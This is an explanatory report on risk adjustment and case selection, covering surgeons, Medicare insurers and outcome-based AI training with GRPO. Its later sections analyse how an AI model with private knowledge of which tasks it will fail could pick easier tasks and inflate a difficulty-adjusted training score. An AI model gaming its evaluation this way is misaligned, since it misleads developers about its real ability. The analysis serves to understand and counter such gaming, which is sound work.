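# Agents' Private Knowledge of Case Difficulty as a Limit on Risk Adjustment

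## Scoring by outcomes and adjusting for difficulty

Risk adjustment is a way to judge work by its results when some cases are harder than others. Health services use it to compare hospitals and surgeons on patient deaths, and to decide how much to pay an insurer for each person it covers. The method compares actual results with those expected for cases of the same difficulty, so surgeons should not be penalized for taking on very sick patients.

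The same problem comes up wherever a score depends on outcomes, including in training AI models, so this report uses general terms. The *agent*, such as a surgeon, an insurer or an AI model, does the work and receives the score. The *evaluator* sets the score, payment or reward. A *case* is one unit of work with an outcome, such as a patient or a task.

### Two surgeons

Suppose surgeons A and B each perform the same operation on 200 patients. With an average surgeon, 2% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients die. Surgeon B has far more high-risk patients than surgeon A.

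| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 150 | 50 |
| High-risk patients | 50 | 150 |
| Observed deaths | 10 | 12 |
| Raw death rate | 5% | 6% |
| Expected deaths | 3 + 5 = 8 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.25 | 0.75 |

A has a lower raw death rate than B because B's patients were sicker to begin with. An average surgeon would have lost 8 of A's patients and 16 of B's. A lost 10 and B lost 12, so B is the better surgeon.

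Health departments often turn the ratio back into a rate, since people find rates easier to read. New York State divides a hospital's observed death rate by its expected death rate, then multiplies the result by the statewide death rate (Pitocco and Sexton, 2017, *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates*). If the statewide rate were 6%, A would get a risk-adjusted rate of 7.5% and B would get 4.5%.

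Small numbers of cases can make risk-adjusted rates misleading. Pitocco and Sexton describe Ellenville Regional Hospital, which treated 42 pneumonia patients in 2013, two of whom died. Its death rate was 4.76% against an expected 2.06%, which gave it a risk-adjusted rate of 10.65% when the state average was 4.60%. Yet a hospital with exactly the expected death rate would see two or more deaths among 42 such patients about 21% of the time. With 420 patients and 20 deaths, the same rates would be almost impossible by chance. The problem is worse for individual surgeons than for hospitals. *Surgeon-specific differences in recurrence rates among patients undergoing burr hole evacuation* compares eight surgeons who drain blood from around the brain. One had three recurrences where the model expected about 1.5, and even that ratio of two was statistically compatible with ordinary performance.

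### Where the expected deaths come from

The 2% and the 10% in the example above were assumed. In practice, the evaluator estimates such figures with a *risk model*, a formula that predicts a case's outcome from its recorded features.

Austin (2022), in *The failure of four bootstrap procedures for estimating confidence intervals*, describes the usual recipe. The evaluator collects past patients, notes who died, and fits a logistic regression, which is a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

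$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the patient's probability of death, and the $z$'s are recorded features such as age or kidney failure. The weights $\gamma$ and the constant $\alpha$ are the values that best fit the past deaths. A hospital's expected deaths are the sum of the probabilities the formula gives for its patients.

Austin's data covered 19,559 people who arrived at 157 Ontario hospitals with a heart attack, of whom 7.6% died within 30 days. The risk model used age, sex and nine conditions, including heart failure, cancer, diabetes with complications and cardiogenic shock (a heart too weak to supply the body). The model had also been validated in Manitoba and California, but it included no measure of how frail the patient looked or whether there was anyone at home to help afterwards.

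A risk model can be *right on average* without including everything that affects a patient's risk. This means, for example, that about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk die. Logistic regression guarantees a weaker version of this, in which predicted deaths add up to actual deaths in the data used to fit the model. That guarantee doesn't extend to new patients. *Validation of the use of POSSUM score in enteric perforation peritonitis* tested an existing surgical risk score on 380 patients with a perforated bowel. The score predicted 68 deaths, but 32 patients died. Surgeons judged by that score on those patients would have looked about twice as good as expected, for reasons unrelated to their surgery.

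An evaluator can fix this kind of error by refitting the model on the new patients, but refitting with the same features doesn't account for the spread within a group of patients whose records look alike. Hospitals in many countries receive a fixed payment for each patient in a diagnosis-related group, a category of patients with similar diagnoses and treatments. *Provider Payment Systems and Incentives* (Acquatella, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an older study of three Chicago-area hospitals in which costs varied widely within these categories. In one category out of six, the standard deviation of cost was larger than the average cost. Some of that spread is luck, but some of it could probably have been foreseen.

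Payments to insurers can be adjusted in the same way as the death ratio, with cost as the outcome. *Risk Selection, Risk Adjustment and Choice* (Ellis and Fernandez, 2013) defines risk adjustment for this setting as using information to calculate a person's expected health spending and set payments accordingly. If the formula predicts that a 70-year-old diabetic will cost $9,000 this year, the insurer receives $9,000. It keeps the difference if the actual bill is $7,000 and bears the loss if it is $12,000. Medicare, the US public programme for older people, pays private insurers roughly this way.

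### Choosing cases instead of doing better work

An agent can raise its raw score without performing any better, by ending up with easier cases. Health economists have several terms for this but use them inconsistently.

Ellis (1998), in *Creaming, Skimping and Dumping*, modelled two health-care providers competing for patients. *Dumping* is refusing or avoiding high-cost patients. *Skimping* is treating them but giving them too little care. *Creaming*, in Ellis's sense, is giving low-cost patients more services than is worthwhile. In the model, a provider that receives a fixed sum per patient creams the mild cases and skimps on the severe ones. Wherever there is dumping, there is also skimping. A provider reimbursed for its costs has no reason to discriminate, and over-treats everybody.

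Later writers apply "cream skimming" to patients rather than services. Acquatella and colleagues use it to mean patient selection in general. *Creaming and Dumping* (Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel 2014) uses it more narrowly, for preferring patients who bring in more than they are likely to cost. In the sense that applies best to other kinds of scoring, *cream-skimming* means raising one's score by choosing favourable cases instead of by doing better work.

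Surgeon A could cream-skim by encouraging referrals of fit fifty-year-olds, dump by telling a frail man of 85 that the clinic is full, or skimp by operating on him and then hurrying through the follow-up. Cream-skimming and dumping can distort the score in the same way, because one adds easier patients to the operating list and the other keeps harder ones off it. Skimping changes the care that patients on the list receive.

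An agent who receives a fixed payment saves money by skimping on a case, but one scored on good outcomes gains from skimping only if the effort raises the score more elsewhere. There is some evidence that people shift their effort this way. Acquatella and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which Danish medical students under performance pay gave more care to patients with a good chance of reaching the target, while patients with little chance could end up with less.

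The same problems arise outside medicine. The British government's Work Programme paid contractors, most of them private companies, for getting unemployed people into jobs. *Support for All in the UK Work Programme?* discusses two long-standing complaints about such schemes, "creaming" and "parking". Creaming means concentrating on the clients who are already nearly employable, and parking means giving the others little help, perhaps only the minimum service in the contract.

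An agent can select cases only if it has some choice over them. Ellis and Fernandez list the choices open to health-care providers. The most obvious is to refuse a patient outright, but a provider can also refer expensive patients elsewhere or set longer waits for the services they need. Rules against refusal have limited effect because, as Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel point out, a hospital can always say that it lacks the facilities for a severe case. Publishing results can make selection worse. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) found that providers selected patients after New York and Pennsylvania issued report cards on heart surgery.

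Risk adjustment is the standard remedy, and the example of the two surgeons shows why it ought to work. A patient with a 10% risk of death adds 0.10 to a surgeon's expected deaths. If the 10% is correct and the surgeon has average skill, the patient also adds 0.10 to observed deaths on average, so taking the hard case neither helps nor hurts the surgeon's score.

Shine (2012), in *Risk-Adjusted Mortality*, argues that hospitals can lower their ratio of observed to expected deaths more easily by avoiding very ill patients than by improving care. One reason Shine gives is that a patient who dies adds one observed death but less than one expected death. This is true but doesn't support the conclusion, because very ill patients who survive add substantially to expected deaths and nothing to observed deaths. With correct probabilities, the two effects cancel for an average hospital. Shine's much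 stronger argument is that diagnosis codes record severity poorly and hospitals tend to under-record the conditions of patients who go on to die. If this gap between recorded and real difficulty leads the formula to give the sickest patients a 20% risk of death when their real risk is 30%, each of them worsens the hospital's score on average, and turning them away improves it.

### Training an AI model on outcomes

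Developers now train many AI models in a way that resembles scoring a surgeon on patients' survival. This method, *outcome-based training*, is a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward. Verma (2026) describes the training loop in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of such training runs. The model makes several complete attempts at a task. A program then scores each attempt by its final result, for example by checking whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known answer or whether computer code passes its tests. An update to the model makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely and the behaviour in low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop repeats with another task.

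In the simplest version, such as the one in *ReSyn (2026)*, the reward is 1 if the checker accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't, with no reward for intermediate steps. The model has to work out for itself how to reach an answer that passes, whereas in training by imitation it learns to reproduce worked examples written by others.

The checker can be wrong. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed around 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. But difficulty causes problems even when the checker is perfect, because a success earns the same raw reward of 1 whether the task was easy or hard for the model. If the model nearly always solves a certain kind of task, the developer learns almost nothing from one more success about which behaviour to encourage. A success on a task that it nearly always fails is much more informative, because the model probably did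 something different and better in that attempt.

A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) adjusts for difficulty by scoring each attempt against other attempts at the same question. As *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning (2026)* explains, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model succeeds once in eight attempts at a hard problem. The average reward is 0.125, so the success is 0.875 above it. If the model succeeds seven times in eight on an easy problem, each success is only 0.125 above the average. The standard deviation is about 0.33 in both groups, so the hard success earns seven times the credit of an easy one.

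The group average adjusts for difficulty, as expected deaths did for the surgeons. In one respect it works better than any hospital formula could, because it comes from the same model attempting the same task and so reflects difficulty that nobody recorded. A hospital can't repeat an operation on the same patient and average the results. The advantage depends on the developer choosing the task and being able to run it repeatedly. When a task is too long or too expensive to repeat, or happens only once, the developer has to estimate the expected outcome from recorded features, as a hospital does for a patient.

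Even with repetition, the adjustment is imperfect. When all the attempts at a task fail, or all succeed, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing. For this reason, the reward in Verma's first run stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased (2026)* shows that losing these groups also biases the average in the ones that remain. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and attempts it in groups of eight, about 43% of groups contain no success and drop out. The average success rate in the remaining groups is about 18%, so the method treats the task as easier than it is and gives too little credit for solving it. In hospital scoring terms, the expected outcome is no longer right on average.

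Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to improvements on tasks that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number (2026)* calculates the weight that a small improvement in the success rate receives when groups are large. The weight is about 4.6 on a task that the model solves 5% or 95% of the time, and 2 on a task that it solves half the time. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, weights improvements equally at every level of difficulty. The developer's choice of formula therefore partly determines which tasks the model gets better at, much as a payment formula partly determines which patients a hospital would like to have.

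### Difficulty that is not on record

The agent, like the evaluator, may have a view of a case's difficulty. Imagine a large pool of patients for whom a risk model predicts a 10% risk of death based on their records. Half of them actually face a 4% risk and the other half 16%, so the model is right on average and checking its totals would reveal no fault. Suppose a surgeon of ordinary skill can tell the two groups apart after five minutes' conversation and operates only on the safer one. Over 100 operations, the surgeon can expect about 4 deaths, while the model predicts 10. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths would be about 0.4, which would make the surgeon look brilliant.

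Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel doubt that risk adjustment can ever fully remove this incentive, because the physician who makes the diagnosis probably knows more about the patient's future costs than the formula includes. An insurer might likewise know more about its customers, and an AI model might have information about its chances on a task that is missing from the developer's records. What happens to a difficulty-adjusted score when the agent can see difficulty that the risk model leaves out?

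## What counts as private knowledge of difficulty

The surgeon who could tell the 4% patients from the 16% patients had learned in five minutes something that the risk model left out. Defining that knowledge exactly requires three variables. $Y$ is the outcome of a case, such as a death or a year's medical bills. $X$ is the set of features used in the risk model, and $U$ is whatever else the agent can see about the case.

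*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) applies this set-up to emergency doctors. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score for judging how dangerous a patient's internal bleeding is. The score uses nine features, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them, and they may be missing from the patient's record. A doctor can ask whether the patient takes them, so here that information is part of $U$.

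An evaluator can't look inside the doctor's head and has to rely on a *difficulty signal* $S$, meaning anything that carries the agent's view of the case. It could be a stated probability, a decision to accept or refuse the case, or, for an AI model, a reading of its internal activations. The agent has *private knowledge* if the signal helps to predict the outcome among cases with the same $X$:

$$P(Y \mid X, S) \neq P(Y \mid X)$$

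If many patients have identical records and the ones who worry the doctor do worse than the rest, the doctor knows something the records don't contain. Alur and colleagues built a statistical test on this idea.

*Hidden difficulty* measures how far a particular case departs from what its record suggests:

$$H = E[Y \mid X, U] - E[Y \mid X]$$

The first term is the expected outcome given everything the agent can see, and the second is the expected outcome given only the risk model's features. When $Y$ is a bad outcome, such as death or cost, a positive $H$ means that the case is harder than it looks from those features. In the surgeon's pool, $E[Y \mid X]$ was 10% for every patient, so $H$ was −6 percentage points for the safer half and +6 for the other half.

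Among cases with the same record, $H$ averages zero, so an agent who knows it can gain only by choosing which cases to take. A signal that predicts how widely costs will vary, but not their average, counts as private knowledge under the first formula. However, it yields no hidden difficulty and gives the agent no advantage on a score based on averages.

### Luck and foreseeable variation

Even an agent who knows $U$ can't foresee everything. The variation in outcomes splits into three parts:

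$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X])}_{\text{recorded difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(H)}_{\text{hidden difficulty}} + \underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X, U)]}_{\text{luck}}$$

Hidden difficulty can matter even when it is a small share of the variance. In the surgeon's pool, the total variance is 0.09, and hidden difficulty accounts for 0.0036 of it, or 4%. The other 96% is luck, which nobody can select on. Selecting on hidden difficulty was still enough to bring the surgeon's ratio of actual to predicted deaths down to 0.4.

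The best estimates of how large each part is come from health insurance. Newhouse, Buntin and Chapman (1999), in *Risk Adjustment and Medicare*, give the example of a person with blocked coronary arteries, whose expected costs are higher than those of a similar person with clear ones. An insurer that knew about the arteries would have a reason to avoid that person. Whether that person has a heart attack is luck, and so is being hit by a drunk driver. A risk-adjustment formula could therefore leave most of the variance in spending unexplained and still give insurers nothing to exploit.

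Nobody observes expected spending directly, so researchers estimate it from several years of bills. Some people, such as those with diabetes, cost more than average year after year. A person's average spending over the past several years explains about 15–20% of the variance in the following year's spending. Temporary differences add another 3–5 percentage points, because someone who was unusually expensive last year will probably be fairly expensive this year too. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that anyone who can see past spending could explain around 20–25% of the variance. They treat this as a lower bound, since an insurer may also know about a pregnancy or a new cancer diagnosis that has not yet produced many bills.

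Medicare's formulas have explained less than that. The figures below come from the *Report to Congress* (2024) by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme.

| Medicare formula | Payment years | Variance in spending explained |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic features only | Before 2000 | 0.8% |
| Demographics and the most serious hospital diagnosis | 2000–2003 | 5.5% |
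| First formula with hospital and outpatient diagnoses | 2004–2006 | 9.8% |
| 2024 formula | From 2024 | 11.6–18.9%, depending on the group |

Brown, Duggan and colleagues report in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* that the 2004 formula explained 11% of the variance, slightly more than the figure in CMS's table. On either figure, insurers could have predicted at least another 9 to 15 percentage points. The 2024 formula explains 13.6% for its largest group, people who qualify by age, live in the community and are not also on Medicaid. Subtracting that from the 20–25% that insurers can predict leaves about 6 to 11 points. The comparison is rough because the estimate of what insurers can predict dates from the 1990s and the two percentages come from different populations.

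Knowledge is "private" here if it is missing from the risk model, even though the evaluator could get hold of much of it. Brown and colleagues found that Hispanic enrollees with a history of heart failure cost on average $3,500 less than Medicare's risk-adjusted payment for them. The government can find out who is Hispanic, and it has the past bills of anyone who was previously in traditional Medicare. Such facts belong to $U$ because the formula doesn't use them, sometimes for good reason. Paying insurers more for people with high past spending, for instance, would weaken their incentive to control costs.

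### Better use of the same records

So far the risk model has been as good as its features allow, so that its prediction equals $E[Y \mid X]$. Real risk models fall short of that. If $m(X)$ is the prediction that the model actually makes, the gap open to an agent is

$$E[Y \mid X, U] - m(X) = H + \big(E[Y \mid X] - m(X)\big)$$

The term in brackets is modelling error. An agent who analyses the same records better can exploit it without any information beyond $X$, and the evaluator can remove it by doing the same analysis.

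This error can be large. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, trained a model on the inputs that Medicare's formula uses, namely age, sex and diagnosis codes. It explained 44% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, against 15% for Medicare's formula, in a sample that left out people who died. (Taking logarithms reduces the influence of a few enormous bills, so these percentages aren't comparable with those in the table.)

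One reason for the difference is that Medicare's formula ignores most diagnoses. According to CMS's report, only about a tenth of the roughly 74,000 diagnosis codes affect payment. In the largest group of enrollees, 47% have none of these codes, so the formula predicts their costs from age and sex alone. It overestimates their costs by 46% on average, or nearly $1,200 a person. The new model ranked these people by cost far better, with a rank correlation of 0.59 between predicted and actual cost, against 0.08 for the formula.

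Old data cause errors too. CMS (2026) proposed basing the 2027 formula on 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending, but the hospital association AHA reports that the agency kept the version based on 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending. Treatment costs have changed since then. *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* (Carlin, Feldman and Jung, 2026) notes that cheaper versions of biological drugs are sharply reducing the cost of treating rheumatoid arthritis, while treatment of metastatic cancer relies increasingly on expensive new therapies. An insurer can see both trends in its own bills.

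CMS deliberately leaves some diagnoses out of its risk-adjustment model because doctors and insurers have a lot of discretion over recording them. Adding these diagnoses might reduce modelling error, but it would also let insurers increase the payments they receive by recording more of them.

### Knowing the case and knowing oneself

A surgeon may also have private knowledge of their own skill. Suppose that an average surgeon loses 10% of patients with a certain heart-valve defect, and one who has specialized in it for years loses 5%. A specialist who fills the operating list with these patients gets a ratio of 0.5. The specialist is also choosing cases using information outside the risk model, but this choice saves lives because the patients would have done worse elsewhere. The patients with a 4% risk in the earlier example would have had that risk with any ordinary surgeon, so choosing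 them saved no lives.

To separate hidden difficulty from an agent's skill, hidden difficulty has to be defined by the outcome an agent of average skill would get. A case is easier than it looks only if it would be easier for that average agent too. The risk score can't separate difficulty from skill, and data on real agents usually mix them. Carlin and colleagues found that people in private Medicare plans had 5.2% higher recorded risk than people in traditional Medicare but used 20.7% fewer resources. Some of that gap may be hidden difficulty, if the plans' members are healthier than their diagnoses suggest. But private plans also reduce the use of care by restricting referrals and requiring prior approval for some treatments, and they have an incentive to record every possible diagnosis, which raises recorded risk.

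For an AI model in training, the distinction between a case's difficulty and the agent's own skill largely disappears, because the model is usually compared with itself. Under GRPO, a geometry problem counts as easy if the model is good at geometry. If the developer instead has to predict the model's success from recorded features, anything the model can tell about its own weaknesses that the features miss is private knowledge of difficulty.

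### Knowledge that only shows in choices

One surgeon might say that a patient's risk is nearer 16% than 10% because the patient gets breathless on the stairs. Another might just feel uneasy and refer the patient to a colleague. Both have private knowledge under the definition, which requires only that some signal predicts the outcome. Alur and colleagues treat emergency doctors' decisions to admit patients or send them home as predictions, rather than asking the doctors for probabilities, and allow for doctors who use unrecorded information without being aware of it.

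An agent's statements and choices can also reveal different amounts of private knowledge. A surgeon could quote the risk model's 10% for every patient but operate only on the safer half. The surgeon's choices would then reveal a great deal of private knowledge that is missing from the stated risks. An evaluator who finds no private knowledge in one signal can therefore conclude only that this signal is uninformative. Choices can mislead too, since a surgeon might turn a patient away simply because the clinic is full.

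### An expert who predicts worse than the algorithm

It is tempting to check for private knowledge by asking whether the agent predicts outcomes better than the risk model. Alur and colleagues show with a made-up example why this doesn't work. The outcome is

$$Y = X + U + \varepsilon_1$$

where $X$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2, $U$ anywhere between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon_1$ is random noise with a variance of 1. The algorithm sees only $X$ and makes the best possible prediction from it, which is $X$ itself. The expert sees both $X$ and $U$ but uses them crudely:

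$$\hat{Y} = \mathrm{sign}(X) + \mathrm{sign}(U) + \varepsilon_2$$

Here $\mathrm{sign}$ is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and $\varepsilon_2$ is a second noise term, with variance 1, that represents the expert's inconsistency. In simulations, the algorithm's mean squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. Stretching and shifting the expert's predictions to best fit the outcomes reduced their error only to 1.92.

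Yet the hidden difficulty in this example is $U$, and the expert knows its sign, which no algorithm could extract from $X$. Subtracting $\mathrm{sign}(X)$ from the expert's prediction leaves $\mathrm{sign}(U)$ plus noise. If the algorithm adds a quarter of this remainder to its own prediction, its error falls from 1.33 to about 1.21.

The expert could also use the remainder to choose cases. If a high $Y$ is good and the expert accepts only cases where the remainder is positive, the accepted cases will turn out about 0.34 better on average than the algorithm predicts. The expert would then do well on a risk-adjusted score despite being a poor forecaster.

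A second expert, who predicts $\mathrm{sign}(X) + \varepsilon_2$, also does worse than the algorithm but has nothing to add to it. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two experts. An agent who outperforms a risk model doesn't necessarily have extra information either, because the model may make poor use of $X$.

### An AI model that reads the same prompt

The definition is harder to apply when the agent sees only what the evaluator sees. Suppose each coding task names a version of a programming language and a version of a library. Each version is either old or new, and all four combinations are equally common. The AI model succeeds when both versions are old or both are new, and fails otherwise. The evaluator's risk model adds up points for each feature. Neither version alone helps predict success, so the risk model predicts a 50% chance of success for every task. An AI model that checks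 whether the versions match could predict every outcome.

Strictly, $U$ is empty here and hidden difficulty is zero, because everything relevant is in the prompt. In practice, the AI model could select its tasks as effectively as if it had a secret source. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, deal with this by defining the expert's advantage relative to a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as all the risk models that the evaluator could realistically build. They call a group of cases $G$ *indistinguishable* if no model in the class says much about which cases in the group will turn out well:

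$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in G)| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

where $\alpha$ is zero or some small number. For risk models that add up points, the coding tasks form one such group with $\alpha = 0$. The agent has private knowledge relative to $\mathcal{F}$ if its signal still varies with the outcome inside the group.

They also prove that combining the expert's prediction with the grouping then predicts better than every model in the class. When $\alpha = 0$, the squared error falls by at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's prediction and the outcome. In the coding example that covariance is 0.25, so the error falls from 0.25 to zero.

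An agent may know more than an evaluator about a case's difficulty because it has extra information, uses the same information better, or both. A physician who can tell which of two patients with identical chest X-rays has a collapsed lung must know something that the X-rays don't show. An AI model that reads the same prompt as the evaluator may owe its advantage entirely to using that information better. Even the model's weights may not be secret, since the developer has them too, but having the weights doesn't mean the developer can work out from them which tasks the model will fail.

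The agent can gain just as much whether its advantage comes from a fact the predictor lacks or a pattern it misses, but the first calls for more data and the second for a better predictor. In the coding example, adding one feature that records whether the versions match would eliminate the AI model's advantage. Real tasks are unlikely to be so simple, and experiments are needed to find out whether current AI models can foresee their own failures better than the best available predictor. The answer will depend partly on the predictor, so a developer can reduce the AI model's private knowledge by building a stronger predictor, without changing the AI model.

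## Why selection survives risk adjustment

An agent can gain from private knowledge only by choosing which cases to take. The full argument has four premises:

1. The agent has private knowledge of difficulty.
2. It can influence which cases count towards its score.
3. The score compares outcomes with the risk model's predictions.
4. Selecting cases costs the agent less than it gains.

If all four conditions hold, the agent can raise its score by taking cases that are easier than the risk model predicts, even if the model is accurate on average. This is *residual selection*, or cream-skimming on the difficulty that remains after risk adjustment.

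### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose an evaluator offers an agent 100 tasks, and the risk model gives each a 60% chance of success. Half of the tasks really have an 80% chance and the other half 40%, but the model can't distinguish them because their records look the same. Its total of 60 expected successes is still correct.

An agent of average skill that attempts all 100 tasks will succeed at about 60 of them, as expected. If it can tell the easy tasks from the hard ones and attempts only the 50 easy ones, it will succeed at about 40, where the model predicts 30. Its success rate is then 20 points above expectation, although its skill is the same. An agent that attempted all 100 tasks would have to succeed at 80 to match that score.

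The evaluator can't tell these two agents apart by their scores. *How can the regulator show evidence of (no) risk selection* makes the same point about health insurers, whose costs can fall below the formula's prediction because they selected low-cost customers or because they run efficiently.

Choosing tasks by their records would have gained the agent nothing, because risk adjustment does stop that kind of cream-skimming.

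Refitting the risk model to the latest results doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two agents each have a pool of 100 tasks, and one selects while the other attempts them all. Together they succeed at 100 of 150 attempts, so the refitted model predicts 67%. That is again right on average, but the selecting agent is still 13 points above the prediction and the other agent is now 7 points below it. If every agent selected, the prediction would rise to 80% and no agent would gain from it. But an agent that then took on hard tasks would average 40 points below the prediction on them, instead of 20.

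### How much selection is worth

Let $Y$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so that a positive hidden difficulty $H$ now means that a case is easier than it looks. Assume that the risk model makes the best possible use of its features. The agent's score on a case is the outcome minus the prediction, and given everything the agent knows, that score is $H$ on average. If $A$ is 1 when the agent takes a case and 0 when it doesn't, the expected gain per case offered is

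$$E[A \cdot H]$$

An agent that chooses only by the record gains zero, because $H$ averages zero among cases with the same record. The agent gains most by taking every case with a positive $H$ and refusing the rest. Since the positive and negative values of $H$ balance, this is worth half the average size of $H$:

$$E[\max(H, 0)] = \tfrac{1}{2}E|H|$$

If $H$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, its average absolute value is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8s$. The agent takes half of the cases, so selection gains about $0.4s$ per case offered and $0.8s$ per case taken. In the example with 100 tasks, $s$ is 20 points and the gains are 10 points per task offered and 20 per task taken. The normal formula would give 8 and 16, because under a normal distribution many cases have an $H$ close to zero, and selecting on those gains little.

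$s$ depends on both how much the agent knows and how much the cases vary. Suppose the agent correctly guesses whether a task is easy only 75% of the time. The tasks it labels easy then have an average success chance of 70%, and the others have 50%, which halves both $s$ and the gain.

If the evaluator adds up the agent's scores, the agent should take every case with a positive $H$. If the evaluator averages them, as in a success rate, the agent does better by taking only the cases with the highest $H$. Taking the most favourable tenth gains about $1.75s$ per case taken but only $0.18s$ per case offered. Publishing averages therefore gives agents a reason to turn away even cases that are somewhat easier than they look.

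The gain depends on the standard deviation of hidden difficulty, not its variance, so even a small share of the variance can produce a large gain. Insurers can predict roughly 6 to 11 percentage points more of the variance in Medicare spending than the 2024 formula does. That would make $s$ about 0.24 to 0.33 of the standard deviation of spending, and $0.8s$ about a fifth to a quarter of it.

This is only a rough guide, because medical costs are far from normally distributed. Brown and colleagues found that 77% of people cost less than Medicare's formula predicts, because a few people with enormous bills pull the average up. An insurer can therefore gain most by avoiding those few. Among people whose predicted costs are three to four times the average, avoiding the costliest tenth would leave a margin of about $7,500 a person. No insurer could foresee all of those bills, so the real margin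 would be smaller.

### The limit for pass-or-fail outcomes

When an outcome is either a success or a failure, the prediction itself limits how much hidden difficulty there can be. Take all the cases with a predicted chance $p$, and let $q$ be the chance of success given everything the agent knows. The average of $q$ is $p$, and because $q$ lies between 0 and 1, $q^2$ is never larger than $q$. So

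$$\mathrm{Var}(H) = E[q^2] - p^2 \le p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance of hidden difficulty $H$ reaches this limit only if the agent knows every outcome in advance. In the example, the variance is 0.04 and the limit is 0.24, so the agent knows much less than it could.

The same expression limits the gain per case offered. An agent with perfect foresight would take only the fraction $p$ of cases that were going to succeed, and would gain $1-p$ on each. The limit is highest when $p$ is 50%, where it is 0.25, and is less than 0.05 when $p$ is 5% or 95%.

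For rare outcomes, a ratio can make a small amount of selection look large. The surgeon who operated only on the safer patients had a death rate just 6 percentage points below the predicted rate, but the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.4.

### Agents that can't refuse cases

If the evaluator assigns the cases and the agent has to do them all, residual selection is impossible. Some designs for limiting selection work this way. But an agent that isn't allowed to refuse cases can still have some influence over which ones it gets.

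Private Medicare plans must accept everyone in their area who applies, but they can still decide where to advertise, which doctors and hospitals to include, and which extra benefits to offer. Newhouse and colleagues give the example of a subsidized health club membership, which mostly attracts people who are cheap to insure. They also point out that a reputation for the best cancer service in town hurts a plan's profits. A plan can select this way without knowing anything about individual applicants, as long as it knows what kind of person a benefit attracts.

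Private clinics that treat patients from public waiting lists may also have to accept everyone sent to them. Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel consider doctors who work in both a public hospital and a private clinic. Such a doctor can bend the booking rules or advise patients on where to go, so that the milder cases go to the clinic.

### When selection costs too much

Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel object that much of the literature assumes selection takes no effort. In their model, a hospital doctor on a fixed salary can save time by steering severe patients elsewhere, but steering also takes time. The doctor does it only if the first hour spent steering saves more than an hour of treatment. A doctor with a private clinic also gains income from getting milder patients there, but even then the model predicts selection only if private work is a large enough part of the job.

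The objection is sound, but by the formulas above, an agent that inspects every case before choosing still gains as long as the effort of each inspection is worth less than about $0.4s$. In the example with 100 tasks, the limit is 10 points, or a tenth of a success. Inspection often takes almost no extra effort because the agent learns about the case in its normal work, as a surgeon does when examining a patient.

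An agent that turns a task away may also lose a fee. If the fee is worth 0.3 of a success to the agent, even a hard task earns it 0.3 and lowers its score by only 0.2. The agent will then take every task, despite knowing which ones are hard.

### A richer risk model

Another objection is that the evaluator can collect more data. Each new feature that predicts the outcome moves some difficulty from the hidden part to the recorded part, which lowers $s$. Newhouse and colleagues cite estimates of how much this can help. The estimates are based on the assumption that a private plan's members would have cost it the same in 1992 as they cost traditional Medicare. Average spending that year was $3,800 a person.

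| Group, by spending in 1991 | Plan's profit per person, paid by demographics | Plan's profit per person, paid by demographics and diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-spending fifth | −$4,425 | −$1,311 |
| Lowest-spending fifth | +$2,134 | +$424 |

Adding diagnoses to the formula removed most of the profit from attracting the lowest spenders and most of the loss on the highest, but a plan that knew people's past spending could still have gained by selecting. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that plans may no longer find selection worth its cost as formulas improve, but they say nobody knows how good a formula must be before that happens. They thought it highly optimistic to expect that the formulas Medicare was then planning would make the problem negligible.

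A better formula also changes which people are profitable. An insurer now wants people who are healthier than others with the same diagnoses, rather than healthy people in general. Brown and colleagues show with a small example that this can make overpayment worse. In their example, there are equal numbers of three types of people, and a plan can either accept everyone or pay to attract one type.

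| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer, having chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cost | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of attracting this type | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Payment, ignoring diagnoses | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Plan's profit | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Payment, using diagnoses | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Plan's profit | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

Under the simple formula, the plan attracts healthy people and the government pays it 3 more than their care costs. Under the better formula, the plan attracts people in remission and the overpayment rises to 3.5. The variance of hidden difficulty across the three types falls by about a third, from 12.7 to 8.2, but a plan that wants only one type gains from the largest overpayment available, whatever the variance across all three.

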